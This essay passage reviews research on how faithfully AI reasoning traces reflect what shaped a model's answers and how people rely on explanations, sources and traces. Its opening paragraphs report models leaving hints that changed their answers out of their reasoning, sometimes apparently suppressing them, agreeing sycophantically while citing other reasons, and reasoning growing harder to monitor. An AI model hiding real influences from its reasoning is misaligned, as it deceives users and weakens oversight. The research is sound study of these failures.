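Anthropic's researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete. When further training led a model to use hints more often, its traces mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

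Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 cases, or about 29 per cent. The fidelity rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

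The rate was 54 per cent for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. If the officer's question includes a colleague's comment that the applicant looks fine, the chatbot may agree because of the comment but give the applicant's income as its reason. The officer would then think the chatbot had reached the same view independently, when it had only repeated the colleague's.

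These rates are inexact because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some classifiers' results hardly matched on hints that invited agreement. A high rate also shows only that the model reported the influence the researchers had introduced, and the rest of its account could still be wrong.

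Someone who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint than someone who reads the trace. In a keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter than traces and have less room for such details, and a trace can mention a hint without presenting it as the reason for the answer.

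Researchers can also test a trace without using a hint, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does not, the altered steps probably had little influence. Young cites work on Claude models in which the result varied considerably from task to task. Another test uses pairs of questions that cannot both have the same answer, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, has probably found arguments to fit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

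An incomplete reasoning trace can be useful to a developer who scans thousands of them for signs of trouble, because any trace that reveals a problem helps. It is less useful to someone judging a single answer, since an improper influence may have affected the answer without appearing in the trace. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, a sign that models can still become less legible as they become more capable.

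### What readers infer from wording and length

Most people who read an answer do not know how faithful its reasons are, and have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each estimated this probability for 40 answers. Some saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's confidence in its answers but did not show it to participants.

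On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For people who read the models' normal explanations, the figure was about 59 or 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

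In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some continued for about 100 words, some for about 30, and some gave no reasons. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with no reasons.

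The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" beside an answer the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, so it does not show how people would react to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence.

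Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. A warning, like a credit model's confidence score, helps only readers who know more than the model or can look the answer up.

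Wording that matches a model's confidence is also only as reliable as that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews later work on factual questions and finds that models' confidence is still higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In its example, a model that is wrong on 25 per cent of questions would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5 per cent.

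### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A cited source gives the reader something to check outside the model's text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. A fictional language model called Theta answered four of the eight correctly. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three sources or both.

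The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any support, people followed the wrong answers more often than the right ones, probably because the questions had surprising answers. Explanations led people to follow both right and wrong answers more often. The measured increase was larger for right answers, but the study did not establish a real difference. People rated the explanations almost equally as justifications, at 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones.

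Sources were the only addition that led people to use right answers more and wrong ones less, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who saw sources but did not open them. Some of this difference may be due to other differences between people who check sources and people who don't.

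All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, and most were accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found many inaccurate citations in search engines based on language models. A poor source may be worse than none, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim.

If people behaved as they did in this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would improve their overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would be right on about 74 per cent of questions with both the sources and an explanation, and 69 per cent with the sources alone. But they would also follow more of the model's errors when given the explanation. A designer who mainly wants to prevent that might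 therefore leave the explanation out.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against the answer. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People followed the answers with contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions apparently helped some readers, but most still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved. With only three such questions, differences between the questions could account for part of the effect.

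Making evidence easier to find may not change how much people rely on a model. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. The paper notes that several participants did little editing because time was short.

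### Showing the reasoning trace

Palod and colleagues tested traces on problems that readers could follow but usually could not solve. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of each person's problems correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

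One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
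| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The researchers conclude that traces and justifications persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion for traces. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as wide as with two-sided arguments. People did accept wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers between them, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

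The participants' ratings are a clearer reason for caution. A different model, which took no part in the original reasoning, wrote the justifications. Yet in 83 per cent of cases, participants said the justifications helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the traces.

A trace that people found unhelpful was sometimes a useful warning. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. A summary that tidies up a confused trace might remove this warning, though the experiment did not test that directly.

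*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 752 people played hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, which mattered more than either of the other ratings and which they knew the AI could not see.

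People's final decisions on those last 20 candidates matched the AI's 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw none of its reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a short version, and 81.7 per cent when they saw a version that went through three lines of reasoning. Participants had already made their own decision on each candidate, so they were not just using the AI to avoid thinking.

The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points when people saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew. They also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates. That left less room for improvement on the rest, which may explain part of the difference. The result still matters for an officer who has met an applicant and learned something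 not in the file, because the chatbot's reasoning can be persuasive even though it doesn't account for that fact.

The officer could notice the problem only by seeing what the reasoning leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of model-written reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a crucial step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

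| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. They would probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to look. Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "it is evident that", reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40 per cent but did not detectably change their trust or their agreement with the verdict.

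Omissions were also the most common flaw that Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six real models. This makes the hint test results more worrying, because leaving the hint out of a trace is also an omission. The readers in this experiment could at least compare the reasoning with the scene in front of them, but someone reading a trace usually has no independent record of what influenced the model.

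### What follow-up questions can reveal

A user who suspects a gap can ask about it, as Chater and Myers recommend, but explanations may make people less inclined to ask. When Theta gave a right answer without support, Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71 per cent of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28 per cent. When Theta was wrong, and follow-up questions were most needed, the figure fell almost as much, from 65 to 28 per cent.

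The same researchers observed 16 people using ChatGPT in an earlier, exploratory study. Each participant answered three questions with its help, then answered them again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Their answers stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed from wrong to right, but in two of these ChatGPT itself had given the right answer the second time. People became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is too small to show that follow-up questions rarely help, but it shows how people can gain confidence without gaining accuracy.

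When a model repeats its answer after a challenge, the repetition is evidence that the answer is right only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 80 per cent of questions, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. When a user asks whether it is sure, it keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Keeping an answer then multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86 per cent. If the model keeps 90 per cent of its wrong answers too, the probability stays at 80 per cent, however good the second explanation sounds. A change of answer can be equally uninformative, because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it.

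Some questions are harder to answer with persuasive text alone. A user can ask the model a question and its reverse in separate conversations, as researchers do when they test fidelity. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, although consistent answers could still share a mistake. A user can also ask for evidence to check outside the conversation. In a study of 16 people by Kim and colleagues, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases.

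Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. If a loan officer asks a chatbot why it thinks an applicant paid on time, the officer will get another paragraph that they may not be able to check. If they ask for the date and amount of each payment, they can compare the reply with the applicant's bank statements.
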